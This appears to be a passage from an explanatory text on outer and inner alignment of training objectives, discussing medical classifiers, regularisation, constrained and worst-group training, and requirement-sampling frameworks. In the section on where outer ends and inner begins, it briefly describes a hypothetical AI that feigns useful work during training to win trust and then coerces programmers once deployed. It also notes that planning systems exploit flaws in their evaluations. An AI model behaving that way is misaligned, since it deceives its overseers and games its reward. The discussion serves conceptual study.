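But someone then has to define the unlimited data. Finnveden points out that "optimal" means nothing without both a loss and a distribution of inputs, and that the distribution can be surprisingly hard to define. For chess, a program can check who won. For photographs with human labels, one can ask what the labeller would have answered if shown a different picture. A language model trained on internet text needs imaginary internet text. Finnveden's best suggestion, which he admits is contrived, is to consider all the ways history could have gone since some past date if quantum events had turned out differently, and keep only those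 that produced the same training data.

Under this test, a request that no model could meet also counts as a failure of the loss. In the earlier one-parameter example, no value of $\lambda$ and no other formula could satisfy a user who tolerates a loss of only 0.09 on each term. A user who tolerates 0.36 on each term but trained with $\lambda = 4$ only needs a smaller $\lambda$. Someone who needs the balanced model B, which no weights can select, has to replace the weighted sum. All three cases are outer alignment failures under the definition, so a useful first step is to check whether any acceptable model exists.

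### Four failures sorted

The table applies the test to four failures from earlier sections.

| Failure | What a perfect minimiser would do | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| A model built for accuracy misses a rare class | Still miss it, if the classes look alike | The loss |
| Heavy weight decay gives all patients the same prediction | The same | The loss, if the penalty is part of it |
| A large network ignores its class weights on new images | Follow the weights | Generalisation |
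| Training on error costs works worse than adjusting afterwards | Make the right decisions | Optimisation or generalisation |

Accuracy is outer misaligned only when the classes overlap. They overlap at the hospital, so calling every patient healthy gives the highest possible accuracy. If each X-ray determined the diagnosis, a perfect minimiser of the error rate would diagnose every patient correctly, including the few who are sick. Whether accuracy is outer aligned therefore depends on the hospital's images.

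In practice, developers train on cross-entropy. A model that minimised it perfectly would give the hospital all it needs, as long as the hospital can set its own threshold. If the hospital can't, the fault lies in the threshold, and the test doesn't account for that possibility.

Random cropping involves two objectives: the training loss, which a practitioner minimizes on cropped photographs, and average accuracy, which the practitioner then uses to pick the cropping strength. Even a perfect search over strengths would choose one at which some classes do worse than they would with milder cropping. For a user who wanted no class to lose out, those losses result from using average accuracy as the objective, except for the apparent losses that came from ImageNet's ambiguous labels.

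The effect of class weights fades only when a network can fit every training image. With unlimited data, some X-rays would still be ambiguous, and the weights would determine how the model treats them, as the user intended. The loss is therefore outer-aligned, and the failure is one of generalisation.

John Wentworth would disagree, because he claims in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that if the optimiser succeeds, a failure to carry over from training to use is always an outer alignment failure. Gradient descent succeeded here, bringing the training loss close to zero. On this view, the objective includes the training images, and there were too few of them to express what the user wanted. Wentworth's rule is consistent, but under it ordinary overfitting would also be an outer alignment failure, and the label would no longer help in deciding whether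 to rewrite the formula or collect more data.

A model that perfectly minimised the cost-weighted loss would make the decisions the user wants. The models that Autor and colleagues trained on this loss fell short of that, since adjusted models of the same architecture had a lower weighted loss on test images. Comparing their weighted losses on the training images could help explain why. If the adjusted models also do better there, gradient descent failed to find a better solution that was available, as the paper's incentive explanation suggests. If they do worse there, despite doing better on the test images, weighted training has probably overfitted the few X-rays with pneumonia.

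*Misaligned by Design* uses "inner" and "outer" differently from the 2019 paper, so its labels can't be applied in the 2019 sense. An inner alignment failure in that sense requires a model that runs a search of its own, and nothing suggests that the X-ray classifiers in *Misaligned by Design* do this.

### Whether a regulariser is part of the objective

Whether heavy weight decay causes a failure of outer alignment depends on what counts as the loss. If the loss includes the penalty, a model that gives every patient a 1% risk is close to the perfect minimiser, and the loss is at fault. If the loss is only the data term, its perfect minimiser would satisfy the hospital, and the penalty is part of the training procedure that kept the model from reaching it.

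The code doesn't settle whether a failure caused by weight decay is a failure of outer alignment, because developers can put weight decay in either the loss or the optimiser. In plain gradient descent, the penalty shrinks the parameters at each step, and software libraries commonly offer this shrinking as an optimiser setting. Moving weight decay from the loss to the optimiser there produces an identical model, but reclassifies the failure as one of optimisation.

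It is more useful to ask why the user wants the penalty. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* (2026), Boge borrows from the theory of knowledge the distinction between final values, which people hold for their own sake, and instrumental values, which serve something else. Writing about machine learning in science, he treats truth, knowledge and understanding as candidates for final values and simplicity as instrumental. AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, is very complex, but nobody takes its complexity as a sign that its predictions are wrong.

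Weight decay is usually instrumental too. In the textbook experiment with 200 features, a statistical formula gave a $\lambda$ of one third for 300 training examples. The same formula would give one three-hundredth for 30,000 examples, although the user would want the same thing from the model. The best $\lambda$ also depends on units. Suppose the hospital's software records a suspicious image as $x = 10$ instead of $x = 1$. The weight can now be a tenth as large for the same effect, which makes the penalty a hundredth as large. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and no class weights, this change raises the prediction for a suspicious image from 2.2% to 18.8%, but it doesn't affect what doctors want from the model.

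The strict test is awkward to apply here because the test assumes unlimited data, and weight decay exists because data are limited. With unlimited data, there is no overfitting to prevent, so any fixed $\lambda$ above zero only moves the model away from the best fit. A user who wanted the best fit could therefore fault almost every loss with weight decay, even one that works well in practice. For an instrumental penalty, it is fairer to apply the test to the data term and judge the penalty by whether it improves results on new data.

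Sometimes the user does want simplicity for its own sake. The hospital may need a model that fits on a portable scanner, or one with so few inputs that a doctor can check the calculation by hand. The penalty then belongs in the objective, and the hospital may want a less accurate model. But weight decay would be the wrong penalty, because a network with small parameters normally takes up as much memory as one with large parameters. The loss's perfect minimiser could be too big for the scanner at any positive $\lambda$, so this loss would fail the test. A penalty on the number of non-zero parameters would be closer to what the hospital wants, and its multiplier would set how much accuracy to give up for each parameter removed.

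### Turner's objection

Alex Turner thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a loss matches a goal. His essay *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* criticises a common plan for building safe AI. The plan is to capture what people want in a loss function, train an AI on it and make the AI care about nothing else. Turner argues that each step involves a serious difficulty or an assumption, and that neither is necessary.

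In his view, a loss is a tool for shaping a network, as a chisel is for shaping a statue, and it doesn't have to resemble the intended result. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat whenever it lifts its front paws. The treats would be wrong if they had to express the trainer's goal, because the trainer doesn't want lifted paws for their own sake, but they still help teach the dog to stand.

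Turner also thinks that people conflate several ideas when they use the word "loss". It can mean the calculation that a computer performs during training, the mathematical function behind that calculation, a formula that supposedly represents a goal such as writing good novels, or something that an AI itself wants to minimise. Turner would keep the first two meanings. He would stop describing losses as representing goals, because being told that a loss is "aligned" with good novels gives him no idea what the trained model will do. He would say that an AI wants to minimise its loss only if he also explained exactly what the AI cares about.

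The X-ray experiments support Turner's view, although they involve a much simpler kind of system. Models trained with a loss that expressed the user's costs did worse on those costs than models trained with a loss that ignored them. Data augmentation also fits his view. Developers train on cropped photographs because this improves results on whole ones, whether or not anyone wants to classify crops.

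However, somebody still had to specify how much worse a missed pneumonia is than a false alarm in the X-ray experiments, and could have got it wrong. Autor and colleagues used that judgment both to adjust the predictions and to score the results. The training loss doesn't have to express the user's goal, but if it doesn't, the decision rule and the evaluation must.

Turner is mainly concerned with AI systems that search for plans. If such a system aims for a high evaluation, it will look for errors in the evaluation, and a more capable system will find more of them. A classifier doesn't search for weaknesses in cross-entropy. Turner accepts the simpler view for chess, where a program can check who has won and developers can reward winning without worrying about what each reward teaches. An X-ray classifier is more like a chess program than an AI that writes novels if its labels are reliable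 and developers know how harmful each kind of error is.

Defenders of the term reply that gradient descent, given enough time, tends to correct behaviour that has a high loss. More training won't remove behaviour with a low loss, so it helps to know which kind an unwanted behaviour is. This argument seems right, and it doesn't require the loss to represent anything. Some defenders also argue that replacing a reward that matches the designer's wishes with one that sometimes doesn't can only make things worse. Turner's dog is a counterexample, and the X-ray results also count against the claim, at least where someone can adjust the model's outputs afterwards.

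Hubinger made part of Turner's point before the essay appeared. He said the biggest mistake in the terminology is that it presumes one way of building an aligned model, which is to find an aligned loss and then a model that optimises it.

### Where outer ends and inner begins

Even researchers who use the terms apply them inconsistently. Rohin Shah's *Pop quiz* (2023) describes two scenarios that he put to more than ten alignment researchers. In the shorter one, programmers reward an AI for useful changes to their code and always judge the changes correctly during training. Once deployed, the AI forces people to spend their days approving worthless changes. The longer scenario adds that the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote useful code only to gain the programmers' trust. Most of the researchers called the shorter scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the longer one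 inner misalignment. But the longer scenario only adds a detail to the shorter one, so if the longer one is clearly inner misalignment, the shorter one can't be clearly outer misalignment.

Shah examines several rules for classifying failures as failures of outer or inner alignment and rejects them all. One rule compares what the designers wanted, the objective they used and how the system behaved. It requires knowing what reward they would have given in situations that never came up in training. A commenter on the post points out that a reward nobody gave can't have influenced the model. Another rule depends on whether the feedback during training was bad, but people can disagree about whether feedback is good if it rewards the right action done for the wrong reason. Classifying a failure by its main cause doesn't work when it has several. Shah concludes that the terms are better suited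 to planning how to build a system than to classifying what went wrong.

Classifiers avoid some of these problems, because anyone with a new labelled X-ray can calculate the loss on it, but their failures can still have mixed causes. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. If a small change would have been enough, that points to an outer failure, and if even large changes would hardly have helped, the failure is inner.

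Whether the fading effect of class weights is a failure of outer alignment can depend on which changes to the loss one considers. Raising the ratio of the weights from 99 to 9,900 shifts the margin by only another 4.6 points, and this effect fades too, so the failure looks like one of inner alignment. But a loss that falls like a power of the margin keeps the boundary in the two-image example where the user wants it, so the failure also looks like one of outer alignment.

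Ngo's category of capability failure, in which a system behaves incompetently in a new setting, fits classifiers better. He reserves "inner" for systems that competently do something undesirable that the original reward would score badly. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* also treats inner alignment as only one part of the problem of making objectives carry over to new situations. A network that ignores its class weights is simply wrong about some patients, so "inner misalignment" would be a misleading name for its errors.

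*on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* proposes agreeing in advance on what the reward function has to specify and what the training process has to take care of. In its example, people expect to need a rule against kidnapping for an AI with general abilities, but assume that a narrow system will learn to avoid kidnapping without one. The hospital would have to agree on who is responsible for $\lambda$, the class weights and the threshold, and would then hardly need the terms "inner" and "outer".

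### What the term adds to talk of a bad metric

Most engineers would say that the hospital chose a bad metric. Statisticians have a more precise concept, the consistency of a substitute loss. "Outer aligned at optimum" means nearly the same thing, except that it refers to the user's wishes instead of a formula for the intended error. When the user only wants to weight one kind of error against another by a known ratio, the newer term adds little.

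The concept of outer alignment adds more when part of what the user wants has never been written down. Boge describes a case from particle physics, where researchers trained networks to compress and reconstruct images of particle jets. They hoped a network trained on ordinary jets would reconstruct unusual ones badly and so reveal unknown physics. Early results were promising, but the images used as anomalies were more complex than the ordinary ones. When Finke and colleagues swapped the two sets, the network no longer detected the anomalies. They traced the problem to the squared-error loss, which rewards a network mainly for getting bright pixels right.

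The test suggests that replacing squared error with a better measure of reconstruction would not be enough. A network that copied any image perfectly would have the lowest possible loss under any such measure, but it would detect nothing. The method works only as long as the network's narrow middle layer prevents perfect copying, so making the network better at reconstruction could make it worse at finding new physics.

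The test is most useful to a developer for judging whether better optimisation and more data will help. These should reduce failures of learning and generalisation, but if the loss is at fault, they may leave the failure unchanged or make it worse. For example, more X-rays would help a hospital whose class weights have lost their effect, but not one that selects its model by accuracy alone.

The term does not indicate whether anyone knew of the compromise, which Boge considers the more important question. AlphaFold2's loss is a sum of several terms, none of which directly rewards an understanding of how proteins fold. Boge regards this as a conscious choice and does not find it very worrying, partly because the accurate predictions have brought knowledge of protein structures, which is valuable in itself. He worries about cases like the particle jets, where researchers may believe for a long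 time that they are getting what they wanted.

"Alignment" is also a broad word. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that a measure can promote alignment in one sense and work against it in another, and asks researchers to distinguish the ideal from the proxies they use in experiments. For a weighted loss, a specific description of the fault is usually better than the label "outer misalignment", which only places the fault somewhere in the objective. Suppose a hospital considers a missed pneumonia 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but selects its model by class-balanced accuracy, which weights a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm when 1% of patients have pneumonia. A developer who has both numbers can see what to change.

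## Stating requirements separately instead of adding them up

A hospital's doctors may not know how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case of pneumonia, but still require a model to get at least 80% of each class right. Constrained training lets them set that minimum directly, which a weighted sum does not.

### A minimum for every class

In constrained training, the user picks one quantity to minimise and sets limits on others. The hospital could minimise the average cross-entropy and limit the error rate in each class to 20%. One of the simplest methods, the Lagrangian approach, gives each limited quantity a weight called a multiplier and adjusts it during training:

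1. Set all multipliers to zero.
2. Take a gradient descent step on the main loss plus each limited quantity times its multiplier.
3. Raise the multiplier of every quantity that exceeds its limit and lower the others, though never below zero.
4. Return to step 2.

The third step follows the formula

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(g_k - \varepsilon_k)\bigr)$$

where $g_k$ is the error rate of class $k$, $\varepsilon_k$ is its limit and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 0.5$, a class with 70% accuracy raises its multiplier by 0.05, and a class with 85% accuracy lowers its own by 0.025. The second step needs a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the average cross-entropy within the class, but the third step can use the real error rate. In the version that *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) describes, the multipliers change only after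 each full pass through the data.

Suppose the user of the one-parameter model wants to minimize the data term $(w-1)^2$ while keeping the penalty $w^2$ at or below 0.36. If training runs to the end between multiplier updates and $\eta$ is 1, the first model has $w = 1$, and its penalty exceeds the limit by 0.64. The multiplier rises from 0 to 0.64, which moves $w$ to 0.61. The penalty is now 0.372, so the multiplier rises by another 0.012. It eventually settles at two thirds, where $w$ is 0.6, so the user can state the limit without having to work out the exchange rate between the two terms.

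In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) compared this method with fixed weights. They trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights, each about twice the one before, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave an average of about 50% to 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 reached the target. The resulting accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

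Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, so the main benefit here is fewer trials. In another test, which required half of a network's parameters to be zero, finding a good fixed weight took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one.

Limits can also describe compromises that no choice of weights would select. For example, a cap of 0.7 on both losses leaves only the balanced model B. Gradient descent may still have trouble reaching such a compromise, because for any fixed multipliers the weighted loss is still lowest at an extreme. Ramirez and colleagues report a one-parameter example in which the plain updates do not converge. They made the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as to the accumulated total. This damped the swings, and training then reached the correct solution at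 every limit they tested.

The stricter user tolerates only 0.09 on each term of the one-parameter model. With both terms limited, $w$ hovers around 0.5, where each term is 0.25 and exceeds its limit by 0.16, so both multipliers keep growing throughout training. This growth suggests that the two limits can't be met together, a warning the weighted sum did not provide. It does not prove it, because multipliers also grow for a long time when the step size is too small.

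Meeting the limits in training does not guarantee meeting them in use. A network that has memorised every training X-ray gets 100% in each class, so the multipliers fall to zero and the limits no longer affect training. Held-back images are a better test, but a rare class may have too few of them. If there are only ten held-back pneumonia cases, a model that catches 60% of cases in the long run will catch at least eight of them about one time in six.

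Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make developers more accountable. Lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, whereas lowering a minimum from 80% to 70% is a visible change that others can challenge. They would keep fixed penalties for regularisation and mild preferences, where a sharp limit would be arbitrary.

### Training for the worst-off group

A user who cannot name a minimum can ask for the best possible result on the worst-off class or group. This requires a list of groups and a group label for every training example, but no weights or limits. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$, the objective is

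$$\min_\theta \;\max_g\; L_g(\theta)$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that starts with equal weights on all groups. At each step, it updates the weights much as CLAM does, but multiplies each one by $e^{\eta L_g}$, so groups with high losses get more weight. It then takes a gradient descent step on the weighted loss. Among models A, B and C, this objective favours B, because B's worse loss is lower than A's or C's.

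The Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well on average by judging the background. On another dataset, CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were the rare group. The table shows accuracy on new images.

| Dataset and weight decay | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Worst-group training, average | Worst-group training, worst group |
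|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With standard weight decay, the networks fitted almost every training image in every group, so worst-group training had little left to improve. It helped on Waterbirds but made no difference on CelebA. Strong weight decay, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual amount, prevented the perfect fit and created a trade-off between groups. Ordinary training then gave poor results on the rare group, and worst-group training prevented this. Whether regularisation harms a rare group can therefore depend on the objective used with it.

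Sagawa and colleagues also compared their method, worst-group training, with sampling every group equally often. After tuning, worst-group training had higher accuracy on the worst group, with 91.4% against 88.0% for equal sampling on Waterbirds and 88.9% against 83.3% on CelebA. The difference was largest on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Worst-group training reached 77.7% there, while equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training. However, worst-group training had average accuracy 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ordinary training.

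Worst-group training always returns a model, even if no model could serve every group acceptably. Suppose some of the hospital's X-rays come from an old scanner and are so blurred that their average loss cannot fall below 0.6. Once the loss on the sharp images is below 0.6, reducing it further, say from 0.5 to 0.1, does not improve the objective. Wrong labels cause a similar problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that if one group has many of them, the model either memorises the errors or ends up with unequal losses across groups.

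Holland and Hamada warn that focusing on the worst group can neglect too many examples on which a model does well. They also found that the published code for SharpDRO, the worst-case method whose results collapsed in their small network, adds the gradient of the ordinary average loss to the worst-case term, so even this method is a compromise between two objectives.

### Requirements as a sample from a larger family

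Limits and worst-group training protect only the requirements and groups that somebody has listed. In *Alignment via Generalization*, published in October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask whether a model that meets the listed requirements will also meet others of the same kind. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, is named after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of how results on sampled examples carry over to new ones. Aligned-PAC samples requirements as well as examples.

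Each requirement consists of a loss $\ell$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations in which it applies, and the highest acceptable average loss $\tau$. For a self-driving car, one requirement might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it crashes in dangerous situations. The second has its own distribution, so it makes no difference how rare such situations are in everyday traffic. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the family from which the requirements come, the aim is to find a model $h$ that minimises

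$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Bigl[\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\;\Bigr]$$

This is the probability that the model violates a requirement drawn at random from the family.

Suppose the limit is 0.30 for imitation loss and 0.05 for the crash rate. One model has an imitation loss of 0.10 and a crash rate of 0.12, and another has 0.28 and 0.04. The first model has the lower sum, 0.22 against 0.32, although it crashes three times as often. Under the new objective, the second model is better because it meets both limits. Even perfect imitation of humans would not improve the first model's result under that objective, because it already meets the imitation limit and its crash rate would still be too high.

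Whole requirements can still be traded off against each other. A model that fails one requirement about crashes scores better than a model that fails two about lane position, if all three are equally likely to be drawn. Someone must still choose the weights, but does so by deciding how often each kind of requirement appears in the family rather than by weighting terms in the loss.

### What the validation theorem requires

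The first theorem concerns testing a finished model. It assumes that all losses and limits lie between 0 and 1. Each requirement's score is the square of the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the limit, or zero if the loss is within the limit. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average score over the whole family of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. A large positive gap means that the training results overstate how well the model meets the family as a whole.

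To estimate the gap, a tester draws $N$ new requirements and $k$ fresh examples for each, then does the same for $N$ random draws from the training requirements and subtracts the second average from the first. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gap with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\log(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil \qquad\text{and}\qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

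For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, $\log(4/0.05)$ is 4.382, so $N$ is 35.056/0.01, which rounds up to 3,506. Each requirement needs 10 examples. The two sets together therefore need $2 \times 3{,}506 \times 10 = 70{,}120$ examples.

Half of the permitted error comes from sampling requirements and half from having only 10 examples for each. Sampling more requirements cannot remove the second half. If a model fails exactly 50% of the time and the limit is 50%, its true score is zero. But in some samples of 10 its failure rate will exceed the limit by chance, so its measured score averages 0.0125.

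An error of 0.1 is also larger than it sounds, because the scores are squares. If a model meets every training requirement but exceeds the limit by 0.3 on every new one, the gap is only 0.09, so an estimate of zero would not rule this out. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's second estimator tests most requirements on very few examples and corrects the bias with a smaller number of thorough tests. The number of examples it needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^3$, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. But with the constants in their proof, an error of 0.1 would take about a million new requirements and four million examples, so the advantage appears only at much higher precision.

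A pass-or-fail test needs far fewer examples. With 60 new requirements and 35 examples for each, a model whose failure rate exceeds the limit by more than 10 percentage points on over 10% of the family of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. However, good models often fail too. For example, a model with a true failure rate of 40% on every requirement is within a 50% limit on each, but in samples this small it will almost certainly exceed the limit at least once. More examples for each requirement would reduce these false rejections.

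### Boosting and its assumptions

For training, the paper adapts boosting, a technique that combines many models and makes each new one concentrate on what earlier ones did badly:

1. Give all training requirements equal weight.
2. Train a model on the weighted average of their losses.
3. Test this model on fresh examples for each requirement.
4. Multiply each requirement's weight by $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the measured loss minus the limit, and rescale the weights.
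5. Repeat from step 2, and finally use all the models together, picking one at random for each task.

The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The first is that a single model can meet practically every requirement in the family by a margin $\gamma$. The second is that, whatever the weights, training finds a model whose true weighted loss is within $\xi$ of the best possible, with $\xi$ smaller than $\gamma$. The second assumption is very strong because it covers performance on new examples as well as the training loss, and it must hold in every round. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not claim that gradient descent always achieves this.

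If both assumptions hold, the combined models meet every training requirement with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

$$B \ge \frac{32\log\bigl((n+1)/\delta\bigr)}{(\gamma-\xi)^2}$$

rounds, where $n$ is the number of training requirements. With 100 requirements, a failure probability of 0.05 and $\gamma - \xi = 0.1$, this is 24,355 rounds, each with its own training run. The bound covers the worst case, and fewer rounds may suffice in practice, but the paper reports no experiments.

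The guarantee also applies only to the average loss over the random choice of model. Suppose A, B and C are the only models available and the limit is 0.7 on both losses. B meets both limits, so the first assumption holds. But B never has the lowest weighted loss, so step 2 can return A and C in turn. Their average losses satisfy the theorem, but the user who wanted B still gets the same coin toss between A and C.

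If no model can meet all the requirements, the first assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies. The weights may then show that the requirements conflict. With a limit of 0.4 on each loss and equal weights, the lowest average loss among the three models is 0.5. Meeting both limits would require an average of 0.4 or less, so no model or random mixture of them can do it. In a real training run, the developer would still have to work out whether the requirements conflict or the training went badly.

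### Where thousands of requirements would come from

The hospital could generate 700 requirements by combining fourteen diseases, five age groups and ten types of scanner. Testing all of them would be simpler than sampling, but the results would not cover requirements outside the list. The hospital would also need more examples, since 10 pneumonia cases are enough to test only one requirement about pneumonia.

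The theorem also assumes that the requirements are drawn independently. Suppose a team writes 50 templates and makes 70 variants of each, and the model does equally well on all variants of a template. The 3,500 requirements are then hardly more informative than 50. In the theorem's calculation, the sampling error in the average score for new requirements would rise from 0.025 to about 0.21.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose the requirements, including the examples, losses and limits. If the agent stayed fixed and used independent randomness, it would provide the independent draws that the theorem requires, though it might have the same blind spots as the model under test. An agent that learns from the model's failures could find more revealing requirements, but the theorems do not cover that case.

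All the guarantees concern the chosen family. The paper leaves open how to make that family represent what people want, and how many training requirements a model needs before its success carries over to unseen ones. Developers can use the validation theorems to measure whether a finished model's success has carried over, but not to predict whether it will. If they use the results to change or select a model, they generally need new requirements for the next test.

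### Making conflicts visible during automated research

A developer can set a limit only on a behaviour that somebody has thought to measure. It is harder to know what to measure in automated research, where a language model repeatedly edits another model's training code and keeps an edit if one overall score improves, because other behaviours may get worse without anyone noticing. *ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for competing behaviours and reports them to the language model.

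ConflictGuide works from a catalogue of 110 ways in which behaviours can conflict. It compares them with the target model's design, data and loss, and accepts a conflict only if both behaviours are desirable and improving either could plausibly harm the other. It then designs measurements, called probes. In a network that predicts fluid flow, for example, capturing the dominant patterns conflicted with capturing weaker ones, and the main probe measured the error on the weaker patterns.

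The search typically begins with 100 edits guided by the overall score alone. For the next 100, the language model also receives the probe results. The system keeps edits that clearly raise the score. It keeps an edit with a marginal gain only if the probes show that the conflict has eased.

In the researchers' comparison, the share of proposed edits that improved both behaviours rose from 7.2% to 13.1% when the language model was given the probes, and the share that worsened both fell from 29.0% to 20.7%. Across five types of model, the largest reductions compared with using the overall score alone were 28% for errors on the main task and 14% for errors related to the conflict. In three searches on the fluid-flow network, the main error fell by 10% in one and by less than 1% in the other two.

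When the language model was given the probes from the start, it focused on the known conflict too early, and the final fluid-flow network was slightly worse than the original. This test covered only one type of model.

Much of the benefit may come from showing more than one number. For an image classifier designed to recognise when it is uncertain, the final cross-entropy was 1.18 with the overall score alone, 0.89 with several ordinary measures added, and 0.85 with ConflictGuide. Xu and colleagues have not yet compared their probes with ones designed without the catalogue, and their cost comparison leaves out the work of setting up probes for each model.

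ConflictGuide does not enforce a minimum for either behaviour. It never keeps an edit that lowers the overall score, however much it reduces the conflict. It can also keep an edit that clearly raises the score but worsens the result on a probe. A developer who needs a guaranteed level on the weaker behaviour would still have to add a minimum for it.
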